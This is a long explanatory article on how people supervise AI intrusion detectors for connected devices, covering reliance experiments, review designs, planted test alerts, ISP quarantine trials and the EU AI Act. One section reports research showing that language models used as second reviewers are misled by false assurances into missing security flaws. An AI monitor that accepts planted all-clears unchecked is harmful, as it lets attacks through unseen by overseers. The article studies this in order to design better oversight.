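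The two results are compatible. If explanations help reviewers by making checks easier, a useful explanation of the hospital camera's alert would probably contain evidence the analyst can check quickly. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to find out who owns the new address. A SHAP share of 0.25 for "new destination" may have perfect fidelity to the detector, but it doesn't shorten that search. A link to the manufacturer's list of permitted addresses might take 20 seconds to check. The screenshots that persuaded the university's analysts were also quick to check. However, nobody has directly tested whether easier checks help reviewers of intrusion alerts.

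Three experiments from 2026 mostly support the sceptics. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who corrected wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Those figures show how accuracy can improve without reviewers catching any more mistakes. If the AI is right 80% of the time, reviewers would decide correctly 63.9% of the time without explanations and 67.2% with them. All of the gain comes from following the AI more often when it is right, and both results are below the 80% that reviewers would reach by always following it.

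In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when its prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, although they became more confident. The published test statistics imply that this study had only about 27 participants.

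*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) describes findings on whether explanations improve performance as inconsistent. A later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that explanations added only a little to the benefit of AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies, which is a reason to be cautious about the 17-point gap between Rajhans's best and worst explanation styles.

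### Judging before seeing the verdict

In one design, the reviewer records a judgement of a camera's alert before seeing the AI's verdict, and can then change the answer. The reviewer therefore can't adopt the AI's verdict without first reaching their own. Researchers call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think about the case before they get help.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets from medicine, misinformation detection and other fields. People kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 34% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. The participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also answered before seeing the AI's answer, which may be why their accuracy rose only to 49.8% with an AI they had been told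 was correct about 76% of the time.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice protects people against bad advice but also makes them resist good advice. It cannot help when the person and the AI make the same mistake, because no disagreement prompts the person to check again.

The method also loses most of the time the AI could save, since the reviewer has to investigate each alert in full. It suits a few serious decisions, such as whether to isolate an infusion pump, better than a queue of a thousand alerts a day. It leaves a record of what the reviewer thought beforehand, so the team can tell whether the reviewer agreed with the AI independently or deferred to it.

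### Two independent judgements and a tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge each case separately, and never showing people the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct decision is

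h·a + h²·(1 − a) + (1 − h)·a·h

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With h = 0.8 and a = 0.9, the result is about 93%, better than the AI's 90%. With h = 0.6, it is only 79%, so a team whose analysts can't see enough evidence to judge well would do better to follow the AI.

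Berger and colleagues compared this method with ordinary AI advice using more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the earlier example, where reviewing all 1,100 daily alerts once takes 92 hours, this would add 20 to 45 hours. The researchers calculated these results by combining answers that people had already given separately, so nobody in the study actually worked this way. None of the data came from security.

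The method was also more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time. When dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer, explanations did not improve on plain AI advice, while independent judgements raised accuracy by three points.

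But the method is worse than AI advice at catching the AI's mistakes. It was 11.9 points less accurate than AI advice when the AI was wrong, and 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong, because cases that mislead the AI also tend to mislead people.

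A hospital could set a stricter rule for actions it particularly wants to avoid taking by mistake. For example, it could isolate a pump only if the AI and one person independently recommend it. A person who is right 80% of the time would then stop 80% of the AI's wrong isolations. Under the tiebreaker rule, both people have to be right to stop one, so the share falls to 64% if their mistakes are independent. However, the stricter rule would also delay 20% of the isolations that were needed.

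### Evidence without a recommendation

An AI can also present evidence and leave the decision to the analyst. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) is an assistant that learns from past investigations which groups of traffic features, such as packet counts or header information, matter for a given alert. It then shows how each feature counts for or against each possible type of attack, without recommending an answer.

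In the test, 13 people classified intrusion alerts, and only one had used an intrusion detection system before. Each person judged four alerts with all the features on screen, four with only the features the assistant selected, and four with the option to switch between the two views.

| View | Correct | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 65.4% | 187 s |
| Selected features only | 86.5% | 142 s |
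| Free to switch | 65.4% | 183 s |

The people who saw all the features also had SHAP explanations and no recommendation, so the gain came from narrowing down the evidence. Because neither group got a recommendation, the experiment can't show whether withholding one helps.

Of the 11 additional correct answers with the selected features, seven came from false positives. None of the 13 participants judged the false positives correctly with all the features. Seven did with the selected ones, while six still got them wrong.

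Participants always used the switching option last, so fatigue may explain part of its poor result. They also said they saw the two views as two versions of the assistant. When the views pointed to different answers, some participants followed one and some the other. More evidence can make people perform worse if they don't know how to weigh it, but experienced analysts might use the switching option better.

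Singh and colleagues trained the assistant on software agents that imitated analysts, because they had no records of real investigations. They excluded network addresses from the data so the model would not learn to associate particular addresses with attacks. In the hospital, the address would be the most important clue, so an assistant like this would need to get it from another source.

### Asking a language model for help

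Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, let non-experts question a language model about a case before judging it. In one task, 34 people judged emails, and in the other, 24 people with a computer science background judged records of network traffic.

| Task and measure | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing: share of attacks found | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing: share of flagged emails that were phishing | 73% | 77% |
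| Intrusion: share of attacks found | 59% | 75% |
| Intrusion: share of flagged records that were attacks | 73% | 78% |

People gained most from the model's help on the harder task, judging traffic records. The model alone found half the attacks and raised no false alarms, so people working with it found more attacks than either did alone. But each participant judged only two records alone and then two with help, so they may simply have improved with practice. The email task used three messages in each condition and varied the order, but its model, Llama 2 7B, was far weaker than current ones.

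The study also counted how people responded when their answer differed from the model's. Across both tasks, they corrected their own mistake 28 times after good advice, ignored good advice 14 times, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one eight times. Corrections therefore outnumbered new mistakes, although a less accurate model could reverse that.

When the email assistant gave a definite verdict, the odds that participants followed its advice were nearly five times as high. Confident wording could therefore help reviewers if the assistant used it only when it had strong evidence, but an assistant that always sounded sure would lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

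### A second AI as reviewer

If people accept assurances too readily, a second AI could check the first one's work. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether language models do better, using software code instead of network alerts. They asked models whether code had a security flaw and gave them notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false warnings that an existing check was missing.

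One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. With false alarms, the share of repaired functions it correctly judged safe rose from 67% to 79%. A warning about a missing check led the model to look for the check and find it, whereas an assurance made it less likely to keep looking. The model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

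Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances lowered flaw detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of them. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations they studied. Wrong all-clears similarly misled Bono's analysts, so replacing the reviewer with a language model may reproduce the problem.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points in the first test, but the gain on new code was only about 8 points and could have been due to chance. Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes barely changed how well it handled false assurances.

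Checking the tool's claims in a separate step worked better. One call to the model tested each claim against the code, and a second call judged the code with the disproved claims marked as false. On 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the tool gave false assurances. It did not lower accuracy when the notes were true. Another model improved from 78% to 84%, though this could be due to chance. The procedure doubles the number of calls to the model.

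Suppose the first AI closes an alert about the hospital camera with the note that the new address belongs to the manufacturer. The second AI should first test that claim rather than reread the whole case with the note attached. A model could disprove all of Liu and Gao's false claims by reading the code, but the camera's traffic may not show who owns the address. The second AI therefore needs access to an outside record and permission to answer that it doesn't know.

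Two AI reviewers may also share blind spots. When Tsegai and colleagues ran five triage methods on one model, the methods had blind spots in common. Using a model from a different company might help, although false assurances misled models from several companies.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

A team that adopts any of these designs will want to know whether its reviewers have improved. The override rate mixes corrections with new mistakes:

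override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

Here e is the share of the AI's verdicts that are wrong, c is the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers override, and f is the share of correct verdicts that they override. A good reviewer has a high c and a low f. The table compares two invented reviewers who each see 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts overridden | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
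| Right verdicts overridden | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Correct decisions after review | 960 | 820 |

The AI alone would have made 900 correct decisions. Reviewer A raises that number by 60, while Reviewer B, whose overrides are no more accurate than random ones, lowers it by 80. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell them apart. A rise in the rate is just as ambiguous, because the reviewers may have become more careful or more distrustful, or the AI may have got worse.

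Both rates also matter as the AI improves. If all mistakes are equally serious, review helps only when e is greater than f/(c + f), which is about 2.7% for Reviewer A. Once the AI is wrong less often than that, even this good reviewer introduces more mistakes than they correct. But mistakes are rarely equally serious, and a hospital might accept several delayed camera blocks to avoid wrongly isolating one pump.

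Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that agreement alone doesn't separate people who relied on the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. Other researchers therefore count how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. Combined with c and f, this count shows whether a reviewer who accepted a wrong verdict was misled by the AI or had already made the same mistake alone. The method requires reviewers to judge at least a sample of alerts before seeing the AI's verdict.

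### Planted test alerts

A team can measure c and f on a live network by adding alerts with known answers to the queue. To measure c, it might replay traffic from a past attack on a camera, marked "harmless", or from a documented firmware update, marked "attack". To measure f, it also needs test alerts with correct verdicts.

Planted alerts are a useful test only if reviewers can't recognise them. They should have plausible device names and times, come with a typical AI justification, and appear among the day's ordinary work. The system must also intercept the reviewer's decision, so that approving a planted verdict doesn't isolate a real pump. Afterwards, the team has to remove the test alerts from its records, or the next detector may learn from the false labels.

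Testing reviewers on more alerts makes the result more precise. If reviewers correct 80% of 50 wrong verdicts, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with between five and six points for 200 wrong verdicts. At five minutes each, 50 alerts take about four hours to review and 200 take about 17. A small team could spread the reviews over several months, but it would learn about the team as a whole and very little about any one analyst.

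Reporting c separately for wrong alarms and wrong all-clears makes sense because a team may handle one well and the other badly. A test with many planted attacks could also keep reviewers more alert than usual and make their performance look better than it normally is. Planted alerts cover only the kinds of mistakes the team has thought of.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording whether people verify what the AI tells them, for example by clicking on its sources. Rajhans similarly suggests logging which explanations an analyst opened before approving a decision. If the screen doesn't already show enough evidence to decide, approving without a lookup is a warning sign. A lookup is weaker evidence of care, since an analyst can open a page without reading it. The log is most useful when compared with results on the planted alerts, because the team can then see whether the people who looked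 things up caught more mistakes.

### Random checks of closed alerts

Planted alerts test the reviewers but don't show how many real attacks are hidden among the alerts that the system or its reviewers have closed. To find out, somebody has to reopen a random sample. If a share q of closed alerts hide an attack, the chance that a sample of n alerts contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one closed alert in 1,000 hides an attack, a sample of 100 has only a 10% chance of including such an alert. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000. At five minutes per alert, checking that many takes 250 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work for one person. In general, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the fraction of closed alerts that hide an attack.

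| Closed alerts that hide an attack | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,496 hours |

Attacks can remain hidden even when a random sample of closed alerts turns up none. If 3,000 checks find nothing, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than one closed alert in 1,000 hides an attack. If a centre closes 13,764 alerts a day, as many as NCSA's analysts received, almost 14 a day could still hide attacks. One attack at NCSA set off a single alert among 24,921 that day, and a random sample of 3,000 would have had a 12% chance of including it.

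The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every attack. If they recognise only half, the team needs about 6,000 checks instead of 3,000. The checker should have more time and better evidence than the original reviewer, and should judge the alert before reading the reason for closing it. A checker who reads that reason first may accept it and repeat the original reviewer's mistake.

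Teams can reduce the work by sampling risky closed alerts more heavily. Suppose one in 1,000 closed alerts is a hidden attack, and half of these attacks are in the 5% of closed alerts where the AI's searches returned no records. The rate in that group is then one in 100, and about 300 checks there give a 95% chance of finding an attack. The team still has to sample some of the other alerts, because they contain the other half of the attacks and the team may be wrong about which alerts are risky.

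## Device owners, hospital staff and plant operators as supervisors

Most connected devices have no analyst to review their alerts. In a home, whoever bought the camera or set up the router decides how to respond. That person knows which devices are in the house and which one has been misbehaving, but usually can't see their traffic. They can unplug a device, restart it, change its password or ignore the alert. In hospitals and plants, a security team may receive the alert, but the people who know what the device is doing at that moment are on the ward or in the control room.

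### When the provider cuts off the connection

The best evidence on home users comes from internet providers that notified customers about real infections. A provider can detect attack traffic and trace it to a customer, but it usually can't tell which device is responsible, so its advice has to apply to cameras, printers and routers alike.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a study with a European internet provider with several million customers. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, sent the provider a daily list of addresses infected with Mirai, and the provider quarantined those customers. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved sites, including webmail, online banking and sources of clean-up tools. If they tried to open any other page, they saw a notice about the infection and how to remove it.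 They could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done to address the infection, ask the provider's staff for help, or wait 30 days. After two quarantines within 30 days, they could no longer use the form.

The automated action therefore prompted the human one. To measure its effect, Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine plus an email, an email only, or no notice for two weeks.

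*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trial, run in the Netherlands in 2019 with 177 customers. Because of a mail server fault, 43 people meant for the email group got no notice, which left only 16 in that group, all customers of the provider's subsidiary brand. The table shows how many customers were clean after two weeks. The figures for the second trial cover the 95 people who answered a phone survey.

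| Group | Çetin and colleagues | Rodríguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 92% of 40 | 90% of 39 |
| Email only | 77% of 40 | 73% of 11 |
| No notice for two weeks | 74% of 43 | 51% of 45 |

Quarantine worked better than no notice in both trials. The effect of email alone is less certain. It made no detectable difference in the first trial, but the groups of about 40 were too small to rule out a benefit of ten percentage points or more. The second trial had only 11 people in the email-only group.

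Many infections disappeared without the customer being notified, because Mirai sits in a device's temporary memory and is removed when the device is switched off. Based on the first trial, if a provider quarantined 100 infected households, about 74 would have been clean within two weeks anyway, and about 18 more would be clean because of the quarantine, or one for every five or six homes quarantined. Quarantine also shortened the median infection from 66 hours to 26, and it cuts the malware off from the people controlling it.

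Quarantine affects the whole household, because the provider can't isolate a single device. Of the 97 customers quarantined with an older notice before the trial, 18 reported that they couldn't work, 13 complained about the disruption and five threatened to cancel their contracts. Among the 40 customers who got a clearer notice in the trial, the numbers were four, one and one. The clearer notice may have helped, but Çetin and colleagues point out that later customers may also have seen more media reports about IoT attacks. About half of all quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who got only an email.

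Only five of the 97 earlier customers showed signs of Mirai again during five months of later monitoring. This low rate is puzzling because, in the laboratory, six of seven vulnerable devices caught Mirai again after a restart, each within 48 minutes on average. Some owners had disconnected the device, but most of the customers who got no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation.

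### How owners follow the instructions

Owners often removed the malware without understanding the problem. About a third of the quarantined customers in Çetin and colleagues' study ran a virus scanner on their computer, but scanning a computer can't remove malware from a camera. Among customers who mentioned a scanner, 60% were free of the malware after about five days, while the others reached 60% in little more than one day. Both groups reached 90% within two weeks.

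Rodríguez and colleagues asked customers which of the notice's five steps they had taken: identify the connected devices, change the suspect device's password, restart it, reset the router to factory settings, and change the router's password. Of the 50 notified customers surveyed, 46 had taken at least one step, but only 12 had taken all five. In the quarantine group, 37 remembered reading the notice, and 25 of them said they understood it. Those who didn't understand it emailed the provider for help. Understanding the notice had no significant effect on how many steps people took.

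In *The Thing Doesn’t Have a Name*, Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) listened by phone as 17 customers with infected devices tried the same five steps, to see where they got stuck. Sixteen picked a suspect device, most by ruling out the phones and computers that the notice excluded or by choosing a device that had recently given them trouble. Only three changed the suspect device's password. Nine switched the router off and on instead of resetting it. One man had no manual for his camera, and the friend who had installed it had died.

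Four of the 17 completed the instructions. Fourteen were clean for the first four days, but three of those had Mirai again within the next two weeks. Çetin and colleagues waited 35 days before classifying a new sighting as a reinfection, so they would have counted these three as never cleaned. Their low reinfection rate therefore doesn't conflict with this result.

None of the 17 owners could tell whether the malware was gone. A router's settings page might confirm a new password, but a restarted camera looks the same whether or not it is still infected. Owners who never find out how a case ended also cannot learn when to doubt later notices.

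The high clean-up rates come largely from malware that a restart removes. Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, tracked 760 customers, including 228 infected with QSnatch. This malware attacks network storage devices, survives a restart and prevents updates. About 30% of the QSnatch infections were still present after 180 days, and the average one lasted five times as long as with Mirai. The manufacturer's instructions contained 84 actions, which the provider condensed into nine steps. Most of the 57 customers interviewed described themselves as technically skilled and didn't find the steps hard. The provider sent some notices late while it was changing its systems. This probably explains part of the delay, since customers tended to remove the malware soon after a notice reached them.

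### Would an owner recognise a false alarm?

The provider trials tested how owners respond to a correct verdict. Mirai's scanning packets carry the target's address in a field that normally holds a random 32-bit number, so an ordinary packet has about a one in four billion chance of matching. Bouwmeester and colleagues consider false positives highly unlikely. An anomaly detector that reacts to any unusual traffic would produce far more false positives, and none of these trials measured whether owners would notice them.

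Device owners may not recognise a false alarm. Nearly all of Bouwmeester and colleagues' participants blamed a device, although many were unsure. One customer in the 2019 trial blamed a smart meter, a locked-down device with no known attacks against it. If a detector mistook a doorbell camera's firmware update for an attack, many owners would probably blame a device too. Some might get rid of a healthy one, since one participant threw out a camera as soon as the email arrived.

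The release form doesn't show whether owners are correcting mistaken quarantines either. In the 2019 trial, customers could restore their connection by submitting an empty form, so a provider couldn't tell whether an owner who overrode the quarantine this way had found a mistake or just wanted the internet back. About half of the quarantined customers gave getting back online as their only reason for following the instructions.

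### Alerts written for people at home

Researchers have also used language models to turn technical alerts into plain advice. The prompt in *ChatIDS* (2023) includes the statement that the detector "has detected an intrusion" and instructions to write a non-technical warning that explains the danger, describes what could happen if the user does nothing, and lists steps to stop the attack. In the test, the researchers treated every alert as important and in need of a response. Nothing in the prompt would lead the model to mention that the detector might be wrong.

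In *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes*, Jüttner, Löffler and Buchmann (2025) tested how such messages should be worded. They had GPT-4o write 60 notifications for beginners, intermediate users and experts. One intermediate message advised the owner of a smart speaker to unplug it for 30 seconds, update it and change the Wi-Fi password. Each of 130 participants rated 30 messages on a scale from 1 to 7.

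| Level of the message | Liking | Clarity | Likelihood of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2.96 | 4.14 | 3.62 |
| Intermediate | 3.77 | 4.52 | 4.34 |
| Expert | 3.23 | 3.60 | 3.81 |

Participants preferred the intermediate messages whatever their own technical skill, but their average liking for even these was below the scale's midpoint of 4. Making beginner messages longer made people more willing to act on them, while making expert messages shorter made them clearer. Some beginner messages gave vague advice, such as consulting a professional, which may have lowered their ratings. About two-thirds of participants rated their technical skill as above average, so the results may not hold for people who struggle with technology.

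The study measured what people said they would do about imaginary incidents. Jüttner and colleagues assumed that the alerts were reasonably accurate, but greater willingness to act is an improvement only if the alert is right. The model also received only the device and the alert's short title, so it had no evidence about the incident to pass on. Someone who got a false alarm in this form would have nothing to check it against.

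A small pilot in *From psychological traits to safety warnings* (2023) came closer to measuring decisions. Participants decided whether to apply automation rules for a smart home. Some saw a detailed explanation of each rule's risks, and others saw only a short risk label. Of those with detailed explanations, 62.5% believed the warnings had influenced their decision and made the problem clear, compared with 37.5% of those with labels. Participants with detailed explanations also changed their first choice more often, especially when the risk wasn't obvious. However, the warnings concerned risky settings rather than attacks, and participants who changed their choice didn't necessarily make a better one.

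High satisfaction with a security check can come mainly from people who were told they had no problem. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese website that lets people check their home network. The site looks for the home's IP address in recent records of attack traffic and scans for devices with known weaknesses. Between February 2022 and May 2024, 114,747 people used it. In a survey, 96% of users rated it as helpful, but the responses came from 4,100 people whose check found no problem and only three whose check found one.

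Many of the satisfied users valued the reassurance. However, the service can miss less active malware, and it finds only weaknesses visible from the internet. Some users wanted more evidence. The most common complaint was a lack of detail about the diagnosis, and one person wondered, "Is this true?" after being told there was no problem.

The service found malware infections for 171 users. Of the 67 who later returned for another check, 59 showed improvement. The outcomes for the other 104 are unknown. In a separate survey of users with detected problems, 56% of those without a confirmed fix had tried to do something about the problem. Among those who hadn't tried, 30% didn't know how.

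Some warnings may also have been wrong. Sasaki and colleagues note that several tenants can share one address, and that a check within 24 hours of a repair may still find the old attack traffic. If the service wrongly flagged one clean home in 2,000, about 57 of the 171 warnings would have been false. Residents would have had to judge whether their warning was correct from a page that advised them to restart the device and update its software.

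### What the ward knows and the security team doesn't

A hospital has more expertise than a household, but no single person has all of it. Suppose a detector recommends isolating an infusion pump.

| Person | Can usually judge | Usually can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | How unusual the traffic is, and whether other devices show the same pattern | Whether a patient is attached to the pump |
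| Nurse or doctor | Who needs the pump now, and what could replace it | Whether the traffic is hostile |
| Equipment technician | How the pump behaves without a network, and whether maintenance is under way | How urgently this patient needs it |

The blocking rule from earlier requires estimates from both the analyst, who can estimate the probability of an attack, and the ward, which knows how much harm a wrong block would do. In the earlier example, wrongly blocking a pump attached to a patient did 500 units of harm, and the threshold for blocking was 96%. If the same pump is in a storage cupboard, the harm might be one unit and the threshold about 5%. An alert with a 50% chance of being real would then justify immediate isolation in the cupboard but not at the bedside, even though the traffic may look the same in both places.

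A hospital can record some of this knowledge in advance, such as whether a pump keeps running without a network, but not which patient will be attached to the pump at a given time.

A nurse and an analyst also correct different mistakes. The analyst might recognise the pump's traffic as a routine update and reject the detector's verdict. The nurse might stop the system from isolating a pump that an attacker controls, because the patient needs it for another ten minutes. In the nurse's case, the detector correctly identified the attack, but isolating the pump immediately was the wrong response. A hospital that records both cases as false alarms will underestimate its detector's accuracy and may train the next version on a wrong label.

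There is also no particular reason to expect a clinician to spot a false alarm. If an analyst calls to say that a pump is under attack, the nurse can object to the timing of the response but will probably accept that the attack is real. If the analyst accepted the detector's alert without checking it, two people have approved the action without checking the evidence. None of the experiments described so far tested clinicians on security alerts, alone or with analysts, so how often this would happen is unknown.

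### Attack or broken sensor

In a plant, an alarm about unusual readings may mean a fault, an attack or neither. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) notes that most machine-learning detectors for industrial control systems can't tell faults from attacks. It draws on interviews about this problem with 19 people, including researchers at industrial test sites, security experts, and engineers at steel and water plants. Their answers confirmed that people and systems behave very differently depending on whether an alarm concerns an attack or a fault.

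Suppose a water tank's sensor reports a steady level while a pump is filling the tank. The sensor may be stuck, or an attacker may be forging its readings. An operator can look at a gauge on the tank and confirm that the reported level is wrong, but it would be wrong in either case. A security analyst can check whether anyone has recently connected to the controller, but may not know that this type of sensor often sticks. A SHAP explanation that correctly identifies the sensor doesn't distinguish a fault from an attack, because it would identify the same sensor in both cases.

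If plant operators treat a fault as an attack, they may shut down a whole unit because of one bad sensor. If they treat an attack as a fault, an engineer may replace a healthy sensor while the attacker still has access, and nobody investigates the break-in.

Plant staff also disagree about what matters most. Zanutto, Shreeve and colleagues interviewed people about security work in industrial control systems for *The Shadow Warriors* (2017). Security workers had to satisfy managers, control engineers, office IT staff and operators at remote sites, whose demands often conflicted. The study describes them as working in "grey areas" while trying to protect their own integrity and credibility. Stopping production over a false alarm could badly damage that credibility, which may be a reason to wait even when the evidence is fairly strong. The interviews weren't about automated verdicts, so this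 is only a plausible consequence.

Some tools are meant to give laypeople and experts the same evidence. *Security in Process* (Lohfink, Duque Anton and colleagues, 2019) presents a display for both groups that uses the repetition in industrial processes. The display draws sensor readings along a spiral, with colour showing the reading and line thickness showing the anomaly detector's result. If each turn covers one production cycle, the same stage of every cycle lines up, and a reading that breaks the pattern stands out. An operator could compare the detector's result with the process itself, which a ranked list of features doesn't allow.

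Other work concentrates on getting plants to adopt such systems. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how University of Bristol researchers added explanations to an intrusion detector to encourage operators to use machine learning. Nunes, Kayan and colleagues, in *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems*, interviewed industry experts to make plants more likely to deploy new defences. But an operator may be happy to install a detector and still be unable to recognise its mistakes. This is a concern because, in Fung, Zeng and Bauer's earlier tests on water systems, the manipulated component was often far down the list of suspected components.

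Neither the interviews nor these descriptions of tools report how often plant operators correct wrong verdicts. *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) recommends interactive pilot projects that demonstrate how a model works, and a plant could use such a pilot to measure that rate. It could replay recorded attacks and ordinary faults on a simulator, with some deliberately wrong verdicts among the right ones. An engineer and an analyst would judge each case separately and then together, which would show how many mistakes each catches and whether discussing the cases helps.

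## What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can supervise them. Many automated detectors for connected devices probably fall outside that class, and the requirement does not apply to any system before December 2027.

### Five abilities a supervisor must have

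The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page puts the main duty on the provider, the company that places the system on the market. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. Supervisors must be able to do the five things listed in the table, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies them to a detector that can isolate infusion pumps.

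| Article 14 ability | What it could mean for the pump detector |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | Knowing that it can't tell whether a patient is attached, and noticing if it starts flagging every pump after an update |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a long run of correct verdicts makes a wrong one easy to accept |
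| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a SHAP share describes the detector and is not evidence of an attack |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Refusing an isolation, or reconnecting a pump |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switching off automatic isolation without leaving pumps stranded offline |

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. Only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, need confirmation by two people, with some exceptions. A detector that isolates a device immediately and lets a person reverse the decision could therefore comply. The article also sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would have to decide whether an analyst with 19 seconds per alert, as at NCSA, can provide effective oversight.

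The article addresses explanations only indirectly. Supervisors must be able to interpret the output, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available", but the article specifies no method and sets no standard for how faithful or stable an explanation must be.

The wording on automation bias is weak, because supervisors only have to be able to "remain aware" of it. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong advice. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

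### Detectors inside and outside the law

A detector is most likely to qualify as high-risk by being a safety component of critical infrastructure or of a regulated product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component in July. A component now meets it if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

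The infrastructure route covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system similar to an ordinary intrusion detector. It monitors an electricity grid's data traffic for anomalies and alerts security staff, but works independently of the equipment that controls the grid. The Commission places it outside the high-risk class, so Article 14 would not apply.

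A detector in a water plant is harder to classify. Suppose it reads pressure sensors as well as network traffic and stops a pump when the pressure becomes dangerous. It would stop the pump whether the cause was an attack or a fault, so its purpose isn't solely cybersecurity. The Commission lists an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk. The detector would probably be high-risk too, provided the government has designated the water company as a critical entity.

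If the provider removed the automatic stop and sold the same model only as an attack detector, the legal duty to make sure people can supervise the system would probably not apply. Whether anyone has that duty therefore depends largely on the purpose the provider declares.

The draft is inconsistent about systems that only inform a person. It classifies an AI system that detects anomalies in a grid's operating data as high-risk because the system supports decisions about matters such as shutdowns. But it doesn't classify another system as high-risk that detects anomalies in operating data for an operator to check, because that system only enriches the operator's decision. The Commission also says that a provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by adding a requirement for human involvement.

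The cybersecurity exclusion doesn't apply to regulated products. The European Commission explains in the product part of the draft that a cybersecurity component counts as a safety component if its failure could endanger people, and that failures include false positives and false negatives. The product must also require an outside conformity assessment, as infusion pumps do under EU medical device law.

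Suppose a pump needs its network connection to receive changes to a patient's dose, and a built-in detector cuts that connection when it finds signs of an attack. A false alarm could harm the patient, so the detector would probably be high-risk.

If the hospital runs the same software on its own gateway, a false alarm could harm the patient just as badly. But the detector is no longer part of the pump, unless the pump's manufacturer supplies it as an add-on or remote service, and this part of the Act doesn't list hospitals as critical infrastructure. The gateway detector is therefore probably outside Article 14.

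The 2026 amendments exclude from the high-risk category products that need an outside assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. This probably rules out most ordinary gateways and cameras, even though a gateway with Wi-Fi is a regulated radio product. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission document that treated AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk.

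The amendments may also have weakened the exclusion for critical infrastructure. The amended Act provides that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components", with no exception for cybersecurity. A recital can guide how a law is interpreted but can't override its articles. The Commission published its draft in May, before lawmakers adopted this wording, so its reading of recital 55 may not survive a challenge.

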